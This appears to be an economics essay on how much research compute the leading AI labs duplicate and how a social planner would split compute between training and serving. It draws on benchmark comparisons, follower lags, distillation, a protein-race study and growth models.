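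Fierce price competition can even lead to too little research. If a lone winner captures only 45 of the 100, each of two labs would expect just 11.3, so only one enters. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, also differ from Loury. In their model, total research doesn't depend on the number of firms and is less than would be best for society.

AI prices have fallen but are still above the cost of serving. Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026 appear to have been a small fraction of its revenue, even though its rivals were selling models of broadly similar ability. Labs need some of that margin to pay for training, but a lab with a good model can earn a lot even if other labs have one too. When that is true, business stealing attracts too many entrants.

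Variety is a stronger argument for rivalry. Mankiw and Whinston showed that when customers value the differences between products, a new firm creates benefits it doesn't collect as profit. In some cases these benefits outweigh business stealing, and too few firms enter. Newcomers can also bring existing firms more business, for instance by teaching customers how to use a new technology. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) shows that too few firms enter in that case as well.

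Having several labs doesn't guarantee several approaches. Two labs may run nearly the same experiments and produce models that write or handle code differently. Customers may like those differences, but the experiments may still be duplication. Labs' products could vary much more than their research, and the temptation to copy a method that works makes this more likely.

A single lab wouldn't necessarily try several approaches, even though it could. If it captured the full 100 in the first example, it would make two attempts, which is the best number. If it captured 45, a second attempt would bring in only 11.3 more and cost 15, so it would stop at one. Two rival labs in the same position would make one attempt each, partly to take the prize from each other. In that case business stealing leads to a second attempt that benefits society and that a monopolist wouldn't make.

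## How much of the labs' training effort is really duplicated?

Nobody has measured how much of the labs' research repeats a rival's. For the five largest labs, a rough calculation gives a range of 7% to 72% of their research compute. The range is wide because the result depends mainly on how many experiments the labs have in common, and they keep most of their experiments secret. Outsiders can compare finished models, which are very similar, and can see how quickly weaker labs catch up. This evidence reveals more about final training runs than about the experiments before them.

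### What counts as duplication?

Labs' work can overlap in several ways, some more wasteful than others.

| Overlap | Example | What the later effort adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated final run | Two labs each train a model that is good at the same coding tasks | Another product, but little new knowledge |
| Rediscovered method | A lab works out a training method that a rival already uses in secret | One more lab can use the method |
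| Repeated failed experiment | A lab tests an idea that a rival has already found doesn't work | Almost nothing, unless the rival made a mistake |
| Parallel attempt | Two labs try different solutions to a problem nobody has solved | A better chance that someone succeeds |

Parallel attempts aren't really duplication, but outsiders can't tell a failed one from a repeat of another lab's failure, since in both cases the lab has used the compute and released nothing. Even the lab may not know whether it repeated a rival's failure, because it can't see what its rivals have tried.

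### How similar are the leading models?

In October 2026, the best models from three labs were almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a three-point gap equals two or three months of progress.

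Anthropic pulled ahead in November with Claude Fable 5.2. Its score of 174 was five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a lead of about four months. Just over a week later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on a different index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Leads were about as short in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale, on which the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. The top ten, from labs including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

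The models do have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. At the index's overall pace, a three-point gap is again only two or three months of progress.

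The best evidence that labs repeat final runs comes from rivals releasing equally good models within a few weeks of each other. Even the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took 56 days to train and evaluate, so each lab must have paid for most of its final run before it could learn anything from the other's finished model.

Models from different labs also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. We would see the 60% rate if both models were drawn to the same wrong answer on 40% of these questions and picked a wrong answer at random on the rest.

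In a larger set of 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

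Shared mistakes don't prove that labs ran the same experiments. Labs train on much of the same web text, so their models can learn the same errors. Models can also miss the same test questions because some are misleading or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Such questions probably cause a larger share of an accurate model's errors, because it gets most of the fair questions right. The data predate the models of 2026.

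### What do followers learn from leaders?

Labs behind the frontier usually match leading models within a year of their release. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, were four months behind on average in early 2026. The gap varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

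These lags are approximate. The four-month gap for open-weight models corresponded to eight points on the index, which would take seven months to gain at 14 points a year. A short lag also doesn't show whether the follower copied the leader's methods, rediscovered them independently or was already working on them.

Reasoning models probably involved all three. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. By the end of March 2025, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released their own. Anthropic had probably done most of the work on its model before DeepSeek published its method in January, because the model came out only a month later. Several labs therefore seem to have paid to develop much the same method within about six months.

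If followers can learn from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but most of the difference disappears when its video models are excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

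The totals differ much more. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, from September 2025, scores 141 in Epoch AI's data, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. Z.ai reached a similar level with about a twenty-third of the research compute spending.

That comparison exaggerates how much Z.ai saved. OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for stronger models and other products, and Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns or leases. The score for GLM-4.6 is also uncertain, with a range of 133 to 147. Still, these corrections would have to be very large to close a gap of 23 to one, so followers probably avoid much of what frontier labs spend on research.

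One way followers can do this is distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, as Denain and Wu recount. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, they would have cost about $390,000, a small fraction of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

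It is hard to tell from a model alone whether its developer used distillation. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because the model could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web. Distillation doesn't remove the need for a final run. The follower still has to pretrain a model before training it on the rival's answers, unless it starts from another firm's open model.

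Labs also learn from each other by hiring. In 2025, when Meta decided to put frontier AI first, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI. A researcher who changes labs can't lawfully bring the old employer's code, but does remember which ideas failed. Papers rarely report those failures, so hiring may keep labs from repeating some of them, though nobody has estimated how much compute this saves.

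### What does a lab save by waiting?

A follower that trains a model later needs less compute to match the leader, because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They use this relationship:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe and found an average k of 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

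The estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only three families of four models each. The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The table shows how much compute a follower would need to match the leader's final run after each of the delays above.

| Delay | Compute needed if methods improve sixfold a year | Compute needed if they improve fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|
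| 4 months | 55% | 27% |
| 7 months | 35% | 10% |
| 14 months | 12% | 1% |

A follower saves this much only if it knows the newer methods. If the leaders keep them secret, the follower must use compute to find them or pay people who know them.

The savings are too small to persuade a frontier lab to wait. At the prices used earlier, a final run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million. By waiting seven months, a lab could match it for about $79 million and save $146 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day. If having an older model cost Anthropic even 1% of its revenue for those seven months, the company would lose more than twice what it saved. Waiting makes more sense for a small company with few customers to lose.

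### A rough range for the five largest labs

The following calculation is illustrative because it relies on guesses about how three of the labs divide their compute. It uses research compute at the end of 2025, measured in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Research compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | Epoch AI's rough estimate |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 60% of about 1.2 million, using its 2025 spending split |
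| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.6 | 60% of about 1 million; the 60% is a guess |
| SpaceXAI | 0.4 | 60% of about 0.65 million; the 60% is a guess |
| Total | 3.6 | |

For an upper bound, suppose the largest lab's research would have been enough and the other four added nothing. The duplicated share is then:

(3.6 − 1.0) ÷ 3.6 = 72%

For a lower bound, suppose every experiment was useful and only the final runs overlapped. If final runs take 10% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the duplicated share is:

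10% × 72% = 7%

With MiniMax's share, 22.6%, in place of OpenAI's, the lower bound would be 16%.

The amount of duplication depends on how much of the other four labs' experimental work repeats what another lab has done. If that fraction is s, and final runs take 10% of training effort, the duplicated share of all training effort is 72% × (10% + 90% × s).

| Share of experimental work repeated | Share of all research compute duplicated |
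|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A quarter | 23% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 72% |

Better estimates of the labs' chips would barely narrow this range. If Google DeepMind's research used 1.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.0 million, the upper bound would fall only from 72% to 65%. But if half of experimental work were repeated instead of a quarter, the estimate would rise by 16 percentage points.

Neither bound is strict. Duplication could be below 7% if customers benefit from the differences between the labs' models. The upper bound rises with the number of labs. It would be 80% for five equal labs and 90% for ten, even if every lab were working on something different.

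The duplicated effort cost about $2 billion to $23 billion in 2025 if all the labs paid OpenAI's rate of about $8 billion a year for 0.9 million H100-equivalents. These amounts are probably too high, because the same rate would put Anthropic's research compute at $6.2 billion, but the company reportedly spent $4.1 billion.

### How much duplication did a race in biology cause?

Economists have measured duplication much more closely in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public database of these structures. Scientists usually upload a structure shortly after submitting a paper about it, and the database hides it until around publication, typically two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either result is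 public, neither can have copied the other's finished work.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. The races involved 5% of the projects. If one project per race would have been enough, about 2.5% of all projects were unnecessary. The real figure is higher, because this method misses teams that gave up or changed direction before uploading anything.

Structural biologists overestimated both the penalty for losing a race to publish and the chance of losing one. In a survey, they expected the losing team's paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's, but it actually received 21% fewer, or 44% of the pair's total. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. AI labs might also race harder than the stakes justify, if their leaders overestimate how much they would lose by coming second.

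Teams beaten earlier could still change their projects. Those that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after uploading. They tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and they were more likely to build on the winner's result. Some work that began as duplication therefore became new research.

Rushed work was a bigger problem than simultaneous work. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) finds that scientists finished work on the most promising proteins more than two months faster than on the least promising, but at clearly lower quality. The difference in quality was smaller for publicly funded groups that had less reason to publish first, which suggests that competition was part of the cause. In a survey experiment, structural biologists who imagined that a rival was probably doing the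 same project planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined having no rival.

Later teams often solved the same proteins again to get better structures, and most had to run a new experiment. These repeats made up 13% to 40% of the structures in the database, depending on how a repeat is defined. At $120,000 each, the 18,963 to 54,816 repeats cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

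Hill and Stein suggest that without racing, the field could have avoided roughly 13% to 40% of its spending. The top of that range is probably too high, since it counts every repeated structure, including any that scientists would have solved again without a race. Later teams may also have saved money by using the first structure as a guide.

These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. Biologists publish their structures in a shared database, while AI labs keep many of their methods secret, so the labs may repeat more of each other's work. But a protein has one correct shape, whereas two language models can be useful in different ways, so a second model is more likely to add something.

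The biology also helps separate useful parallel attempts from duplication. Getting a protein to form crystals depends largely on luck, so success is more likely if several teams try. Once one team has crystals, the remaining work is fairly predictable, and Hill and Stein argue that a second team adds little. In AI, experiments on an unsolved problem are like trying to grow the crystals, while a final training run with a proven recipe is like the work that follows.

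### When is repeated work useful?

Labs need to do some research of their own to make use of other people's. In a 1990 article, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's own research helps it to recognise, understand and apply valuable outside knowledge, an ability they called absorptive capacity. For example, an AI lab that has never run large reinforcement learning experiments may fail to reproduce a result from a rival's paper, because the right settings depend on the lab's own data and software.

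The followers' spending is consistent with this. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from published papers and the frontier labs' models, yet they still spent most of their research compute on things other than the final training runs of released models. Some of that compute may have gone to understanding other labs' methods, but some probably went to original research or to working out what the leaders were keeping secret. The accounts don't separate these uses.

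Absorptive capacity can justify only part of the repetition. If a lab spends $100 million repeating known results and its researchers learn enough to save $60 million on later work, the other $40 million is wasted. The researchers might have learned the same things for much less from a detailed report by the lab that got the results first.

Repeating an experiment checks the original result, but the first repeat is usually the most informative. Later tests of the same idea add little unless the labs change something important.

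Separately trained models can also check each other's answers, but shared errors weaken the check. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If each picks at random among three wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer, and so miss the error, on 0.33% of all questions. If they instead give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues measured, they will miss the error on 0.6% of all questions. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

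Having several models can also protect people from one model's mistakes, though less than the number of models suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated. Some agreement is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every employer, but the models' shared errors probably account for part of the gap.

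Rival models also give customers an alternative when one service fails. If each lab's service fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two services fail together 0.01% of the time and three fail together 0.0001% of the time. A fourth or fifth adds very little. This backup requires a few separately run models with enough chips to serve extra customers, so it can justify some repeated final training runs, but it doesn't require each lab to repeat the others' failed experiments.

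## How would a social planner divide the compute?

A social planner would have labs repeat less of each other's training, but wouldn't necessarily want a smaller share of compute to go to research. Business stealing pushes rival labs to train too much, but labs also keep only part of the value their research creates, which pushes them to train too little. Evidence from other industries suggests that firms do too little research overall, though the leading AI labs probably overlap more than most of the firms studied. The calculations that follow ignore harm from AI, which a planner would count as a further downside of training.

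### A market with 12 units of compute

As an illustration, suppose a market has 12 units of compute and customers get this much value from it:

value = √(training compute) × serving compute

Doubling the compute for serving doubles the total value of the answers, because the labs can answer twice as many questions. Training compute has to quadruple to double the value of each answer. "Training" here means all research compute, since Denain and Wu found that most of it goes to work other than final training runs.

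| Training | Serving | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 14.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 11.3 |

A single lab gets the most value, 16, by using 4 units of compute for training and 8 for serving. At that split, a little more compute would add the same value in either use. The lab uses a third of its compute for training, less than in the even split that Epoch AI derives, because in this formula 1% more training compute raises value about half as much as 1% more serving compute.

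Now suppose four labs have 3 units each and share nothing. Each does best by using 1 unit for training and 2 for serving, which produces a value of 2, so the four labs produce 8 in total. Together they still use 4 units for training and 8 for serving, but they produce half the value because every customer gets a model trained with 1 unit instead of 4.

An outsider with perfect figures on how labs divide their compute, but no other data, therefore couldn't tell these two markets apart or work out how much of the training was duplication.

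The loss of half depends on the assumption that value rises with the square root of training. Four separate labs would lose only 13% if value rose with the 0.1 power of training, and 75% if it rose in proportion to training. The illustration also treats all four models as interchangeable. If customers value the differences between them, four labs could be worth having, but under the square-root assumption those differences would have to double the value of each unit of serving.

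### When do rivals train too much?

So far each lab's revenue has matched the value it provides, so each has chosen the split a planner would want for it. Now suppose customers also choose between labs by comparing their models. If T is a lab's training compute, S its serving compute and R its rivals' average training compute, revenue might be:

revenue = √T × S × √(T ÷ R)

The last term is business stealing, which occurs when a lab trains more than its rivals and takes some of their customers. Suppose all four labs start with 1 unit of training. If one lab raises this to 1.5, its revenue rises from 2 to 2.25, even though it has less compute left for serving. The other labs have the same incentive, but when all four train with 1.5 units, none is ahead. Each then earns 1.84 instead of 2, and the total value falls from 8 to 7.3.

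Labs can also train too little. Suppose customers don't compare models, and the price a lab can charge rises with only the 0.2 power of its training compute, while the value to customers still rises with the 0.5 power. Each lab then trains with 0.5 units and serves with 2.5, and the total value is 7.1.

| Market | Training per lab | Serving per lab | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 4 | 8 | 16 |
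| Four labs, revenue matches value | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Four labs, customers also compare models | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Four labs, price rises slowly with training | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Four labs, both effects | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.8 |

In general, let value rise with the power v of training, let price rise with the power k, and let the comparison with rivals add a power r. A lab that wants the most revenue uses this share of its compute for training:

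(k + r) ÷ (1 + k + r)

The planner would want v ÷ (1 + v). Labs therefore train too much when k + r is greater than v, or:

r > v − k

The right-hand side is the part of quality's value that labs don't capture. In the example, v is 0.5 and k is 0.2, so labs train too much if r is above 0.3. If r is exactly 0.3, a lab that trains with 10% more compute than its rivals gains about 3% in revenue solely from how its model compares with theirs. The condition shows which quantities to measure, but nobody has measured r or k for AI labs, so we don't know whether they train too much.

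A poor split also loses much less value than duplication in these examples. It loses 8% or 12% of the value that four labs could produce, while dividing the training among four labs loses half. The split would lose another half only if the labs used about 78% or 4% of their compute for training. A lab that used two thirds of its compute for training would lose 29%. But the illustration has no growth, and a lab with fast-growing demand has good reason to use that much for research.

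Rivalry can also reduce training in a way the formula leaves out, because labs compete to release models early. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI could have made GPT-5's final training run larger but probably chose not to because of market pressure. Including experiments, OpenAI probably still used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

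### How much of research's value do firms keep?

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that US innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured around 7% at first, and their extra profits then shrank by roughly a fifth each year.

AI labs could do better or worse than this. They keep their best models' parameters on their own computers and charge for every use, which makes the models harder to copy than many inventions. But a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months, so the extra profit from a better model could shrink by much more than a fifth each year.

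Labs that keep little of the value they create have less reason to buy compute, but they don't necessarily put too small a share of it into training. If each lab in the illustration kept 2% of the value it created, its revenue would be 2% as large for every possible split, and 1 unit of training with 2 of serving would still earn the most. Low capture reduces training's share only if labs keep a smaller part of the gain from better models than of the gain from more answers. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore more useful for judging how much firms invest in total than how they divide it.

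Spillovers do affect the split directly, because rivals learn from a lab's research but not from the answers it sells. They reduce the waste from duplication, but they also tempt each lab to leave training to the others. Suppose that, in the illustration, each unit of training by one lab helps each of the other three as much as a quarter of a unit of its own training. Each lab then trains with 0.67 units. The total value is 10.1, compared with 8 without spillovers, and it would be 10.6 if each lab trained with 1 unit. If every lab benefited fully from the others' training, each would train with only 0.33 units, and the total value would be 12.3 out of a possible 16.

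### Spillovers against business stealing

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) finds that spillovers are larger than business stealing across US firms. It estimates that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firms that pay for it.

The two effects are hard to separate because one firm's research can both help another firm's engineers and take away its customers. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured how close firms are in the technologies they use and, separately, in the products they sell. A maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines, for instance, might use similar technology but have different customers, so one can learn from the other without losing sales to it. Firms that sell similar products based on different technologies lose sales to each other without learning much.

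Firms might also increase their research at the same time because their field has become promising. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter the cost of research for reasons unrelated to any particular discovery. They also found that research by smaller firms is worth less to society, because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn.

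The gap between social and private returns may have widened since then. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) added data up to 2015 and found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s. However, society's return from a little more research had risen from three to four times the firm's own return.

Some of this probably carries over to AI. In an earlier version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues also found spillovers within three high-tech sectors. Frontier labs don't work in niches, and followers such as Z.ai appear to have learned a lot from the labs' research.

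But the five largest labs are close in technology and products, so a lab that learns from a rival's research often loses customers because of it too. The labs also keep many of their methods secret. A fourfold ratio could be about right for research that the rest of the economy can use, but much too high for a training run that mainly matches a competitor's model. The studies average over many industries, so we can't use them to distinguish between the two cases.

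### Is there too little research overall?

Economists who add up all the effects of research usually conclude that firms do too little of it. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1998) used estimated rates of return to calculate the best amount of research, and conservatively put it at two to four times the actual amount.

Those rates of return don't show how much each effect contributes. Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a model of economic growth with four reasons why firms might choose the wrong amount:

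| Effect | Direction | How it could apply to AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms capture only part of an innovation's value | Too little research | Customers gain more from a better model than they pay |
| Later researchers build on the results | Too little research | Other labs use a published method |
| New products replace old ones | Too much research | A new model takes an old model's customers |
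| Firms duplicate each other's work | Too much research | Labs run the same experiments |

With realistic settings, firms in this model typically do too little research. They do too much only if duplication is strong and interest rates are also high. Many of the benefits of research go to later researchers, and a high interest rate makes those future benefits worth less today.

AI could be closer to this exception than most industries, because labs may duplicate a lot of work and their models become outdated so quickly that much of the benefit has to come soon. But Jones and Williams modelled research across the whole economy, and other fields may have little duplication, so their results don't show whether AI labs in particular do too much research.

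A market can also have too little research and too much duplication at the same time. In the 12-unit market, a planner might want to buy 8 more units of compute and still have one lab do all the training. Evidence that society needs more AI research therefore doesn't justify four labs running the same experiment. It also doesn't show that research should get a larger share of the compute, because a planner who bought more chips might use most of them for serving.

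### Market power and quality

A lab with market power can choose the wrong quality even if nothing spills over to other firms. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist considers how much a better product is worth to its marginal customers, those only just willing to buy, while a planner considers how much it is worth to all customers.

Suppose a better model would be worth an extra $10 a month to the average customer but only $4 to the marginal ones. With 100 customers, the lab could raise its price by $4 and collect another $400 a month without losing anyone. The improvement would be worth $1,000 a month to the customers. If it cost $700 a month, the lab would turn it down, although the planner would make it. If the marginal customers cared more about quality than the others did, the lab could train too much instead.

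Labs' marginal customers may well be people with simple questions, who gain little from a stronger model, while software companies gain a lot. Labs would then use too little compute for training. But they reduce the problem by selling several models at different prices. Anthropic, for example, can charge software companies more for its strongest model without raising the price of a simpler one.

Hao and Merrill cite Spence for the idea that quality increases demand, but their model doesn't include the distortion he described, in which a monopolist chooses quality to suit its marginal customers rather than its average ones. They assume that a better AI model raises the price every customer would pay by the same amount, so marginal and average customers gain equally. Their monopolist still trains too little because it charges more than the cost of serving and so has fewer customers to benefit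 from a better model.

### What do mark-ups do to the split?

In the earlier monopoly example, the serving cost was $10, the lab charged $50, and the most anyone would pay was $90. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so the lab sells half as much as it would at $10. Customers who would pay between $10 and $50 go without, which loses a quarter of what the model could be worth before training costs.

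Hao and Merrill's equations can be used to compare their monopolist with a social planner, though Hao and Merrill don't do this themselves. With the same numbers and γ still at −1, a planner would train a model about 41% larger than the monopolist's, charge only what the model costs to run, and sell about 2.1 times as much. It would spend twice as much on training and three times as much on serving, so training's share of the total would be 36% instead of 46%. A monopolist can therefore train too little and still put too large a share of its spending into training.

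Frontier labs have rivals, so they can't charge as much as a monopolist. But Anthropic's mark-up still appears large, and the jump in use when it cut the price of Opus suggests that the old price had limited how much many customers used it.

The planner in this calculation can buy as many chips as it likes. If the supply is limited, the right split depends on how much society gains from an extra chip in each use, compared with what the lab gains. Suppose the lab earns the same from one more chip in either use, and society gains four times as much from research as the lab does, which is the ratio Lucking and colleagues found for US firms.

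If the lab sets its price to maximise profit, it has to cut the price for every customer to sell a little more. At $50, one more sale adds only $10 to revenue, but the buyer values it at $50. Society gains five times as much as the lab, slightly more than the four times it gains from research, so the planner would move some chips to serving.

In a shortage, the lab might instead keep the price at $50 and turn customers away at random. One more sale then adds the full $50 to revenue, because the lab doesn't have to cut its price. The customers it turns away value the service at $70 on average, halfway between $50 and $90, so society gains only 1.4 times as much as the lab. In this case, the planner would move chips to research.

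Anthropic's limits on use in April 2026 were closer to the second case. A planner would take chips away from serving there even though customers are queuing, because their willingness to pay the full price already gives the lab a strong reason to serve them. This result depends heavily on the fourfold ratio. If the research mostly repeated a rival's and was worth no more to society than to the lab, the planner would move chips to serving in both cases.

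### How GATE's planner sets training over time

Economists at Epoch AI and their colleagues built a much larger model with a social planner, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It simulates how investment in AI could automate work and speed up economic growth. The planner chooses how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. It also divides the available compute between training AI systems and running them.

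GATE measures effective compute, which counts operations and adjusts for better software. At each moment, the planner adds some of it to a single training run that never ends:

growth in the size of the run = effective compute used for training now

The social planner can use the compute not spent on training to run "digital workers", copies of the AI system that do tasks people would otherwise do. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while more compute for running it provides more workers for the tasks it can already do.

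The planner can partly make up for a small training run by using more compute on each task. With GATE's default settings, a task that calls for a training run ten times as large as the current one takes 100 times the minimum compute. If a task calls for a run more than about 316 times as large, the AI can't do it at all. An estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* implies that the first task would take 25 times the minimum compute instead of 100. Running a weaker system for longer would then be a better substitute for a larger training run, and the planner would have less reason to train early.

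Compute used to run AI produces output only once, while compute added to the training run reduces the compute needed for hard tasks in every later year and lets AI do new ones sooner. The planner weighs these future benefits against the output it gives up today, so the best share for training changes over time.

With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of the world's economic output on AI development, nearly $20 trillion a year, long before AI produces much. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the model's simplifications, such as the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment like robots. Its guide to the model says that the results aren't forecasts and that the model is most useful for studying general patterns.

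GATE's planner can also use chips that no single lab controls. By default, the model starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and enough compute to run AI systems at 10²⁸ operations a year. That compute could complete the training run in less than two days. GATE's early surge in training therefore shows what the world could do by pooling its chips, and an individual lab couldn't match it.

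### Can GATE represent duplication?

GATE can't represent several labs training similar models because it has only one training run. Once the planner has paid for that run, any number of digital workers can use the result. The paper lists the lack of competing firms among its main limitations and says that assuming coordinated investment may give a misleading picture of how fast AI progresses.

Two features of GATE resemble duplication but don't capture it. The first is diminishing returns to research spending. In GATE, doubling spending on software research speeds up progress by only about 10%. The paper calls this a "stepping on toes" effect, a term economists use for researchers getting in each other's way, partly by duplicating work. But GATE treats the effect as a fact about technology that even a planner can't reduce through better coordination, so it can't show how much a planner would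 save by ending the duplication.

The other feature is an optional setting called the R&D wedge, which makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a firm would if much of the value went to others. The planner then spends less on improving chips and software. The wedge represents low capture and spillovers, but GATE has no setting for business stealing, which would push spending up and is the main reason there might be too much research. Comparing GATE's standard results with those from the wedge therefore always shows too little research.

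Suppose, as a rough model of duplication, that four labs each have a quarter of the training compute and share nothing. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, each lab would reach a run of any given size about ten months later than one lab with all the compute. That delay is an upper limit because real labs learn from each other. A planner who expects enormous benefits from automation could still consider a ten-month delay a large loss.

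### Does competition lead to the right amount of compute per answer?

A planner would also care how labs use their serving compute. Labs that charge by the token earn more when a model reasons for longer or tries a question several times, even if the answer barely improves. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) shows that competition doesn't always prevent this.

In one example, two providers charge 25% more than their costs, and a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

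| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Left for the customer | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low compute | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $1.15 |
| First, high compute | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.80 |
| Second, low compute | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.50 |
| Second, high compute | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | −$8.10 |

The total benefit is the value of the answer minus the cost of producing it. It is highest when the first provider uses its low setting, but the provider makes 6 cents on that setting and 25 cents on the high one. Even on the high setting, it offers the customer more than its rival can. It therefore chooses the high setting, which uses four times as much compute and lowers the total benefit by 35 cents.

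Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If customers always choose the best value, the provider that can offer the most value gets all of them. It uses as much compute as it can while still offering more value than the second-best provider could. They also prove that the market always has a stable outcome, in which no provider gains by changing its setting alone. Providers reach this outcome if they keep making changes that raise their own profit.

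The waste in the example comes from weak competition. If the second provider could leave the customer with 60 cents, the first would lose the sale on the high setting and have to use the low one. The result also depends on how much customers value accuracy. The high setting costs 75 cents more and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, so it would be worth using if each point were worth more than 3.75 cents. A point could easily be worth that much in a difficult engineering job.

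### How large is the waste in experiments?

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated markets with small open models to estimate the size of the problem. In one market, nine Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters competed to answer school mathematics questions. Each provider could have its model generate between one and 64 answers, and a separate model picked the best. The simulation used typical token prices and assumed a 25% mark-up and a dollar value for accuracy.

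The price of anarchy measures waste as the best possible total benefit divided by the benefit the market produces. It was 1.19 in this market, so competition wasted 16% of the possible benefit. In a second market, with three reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1, the loss was about 0.6%.

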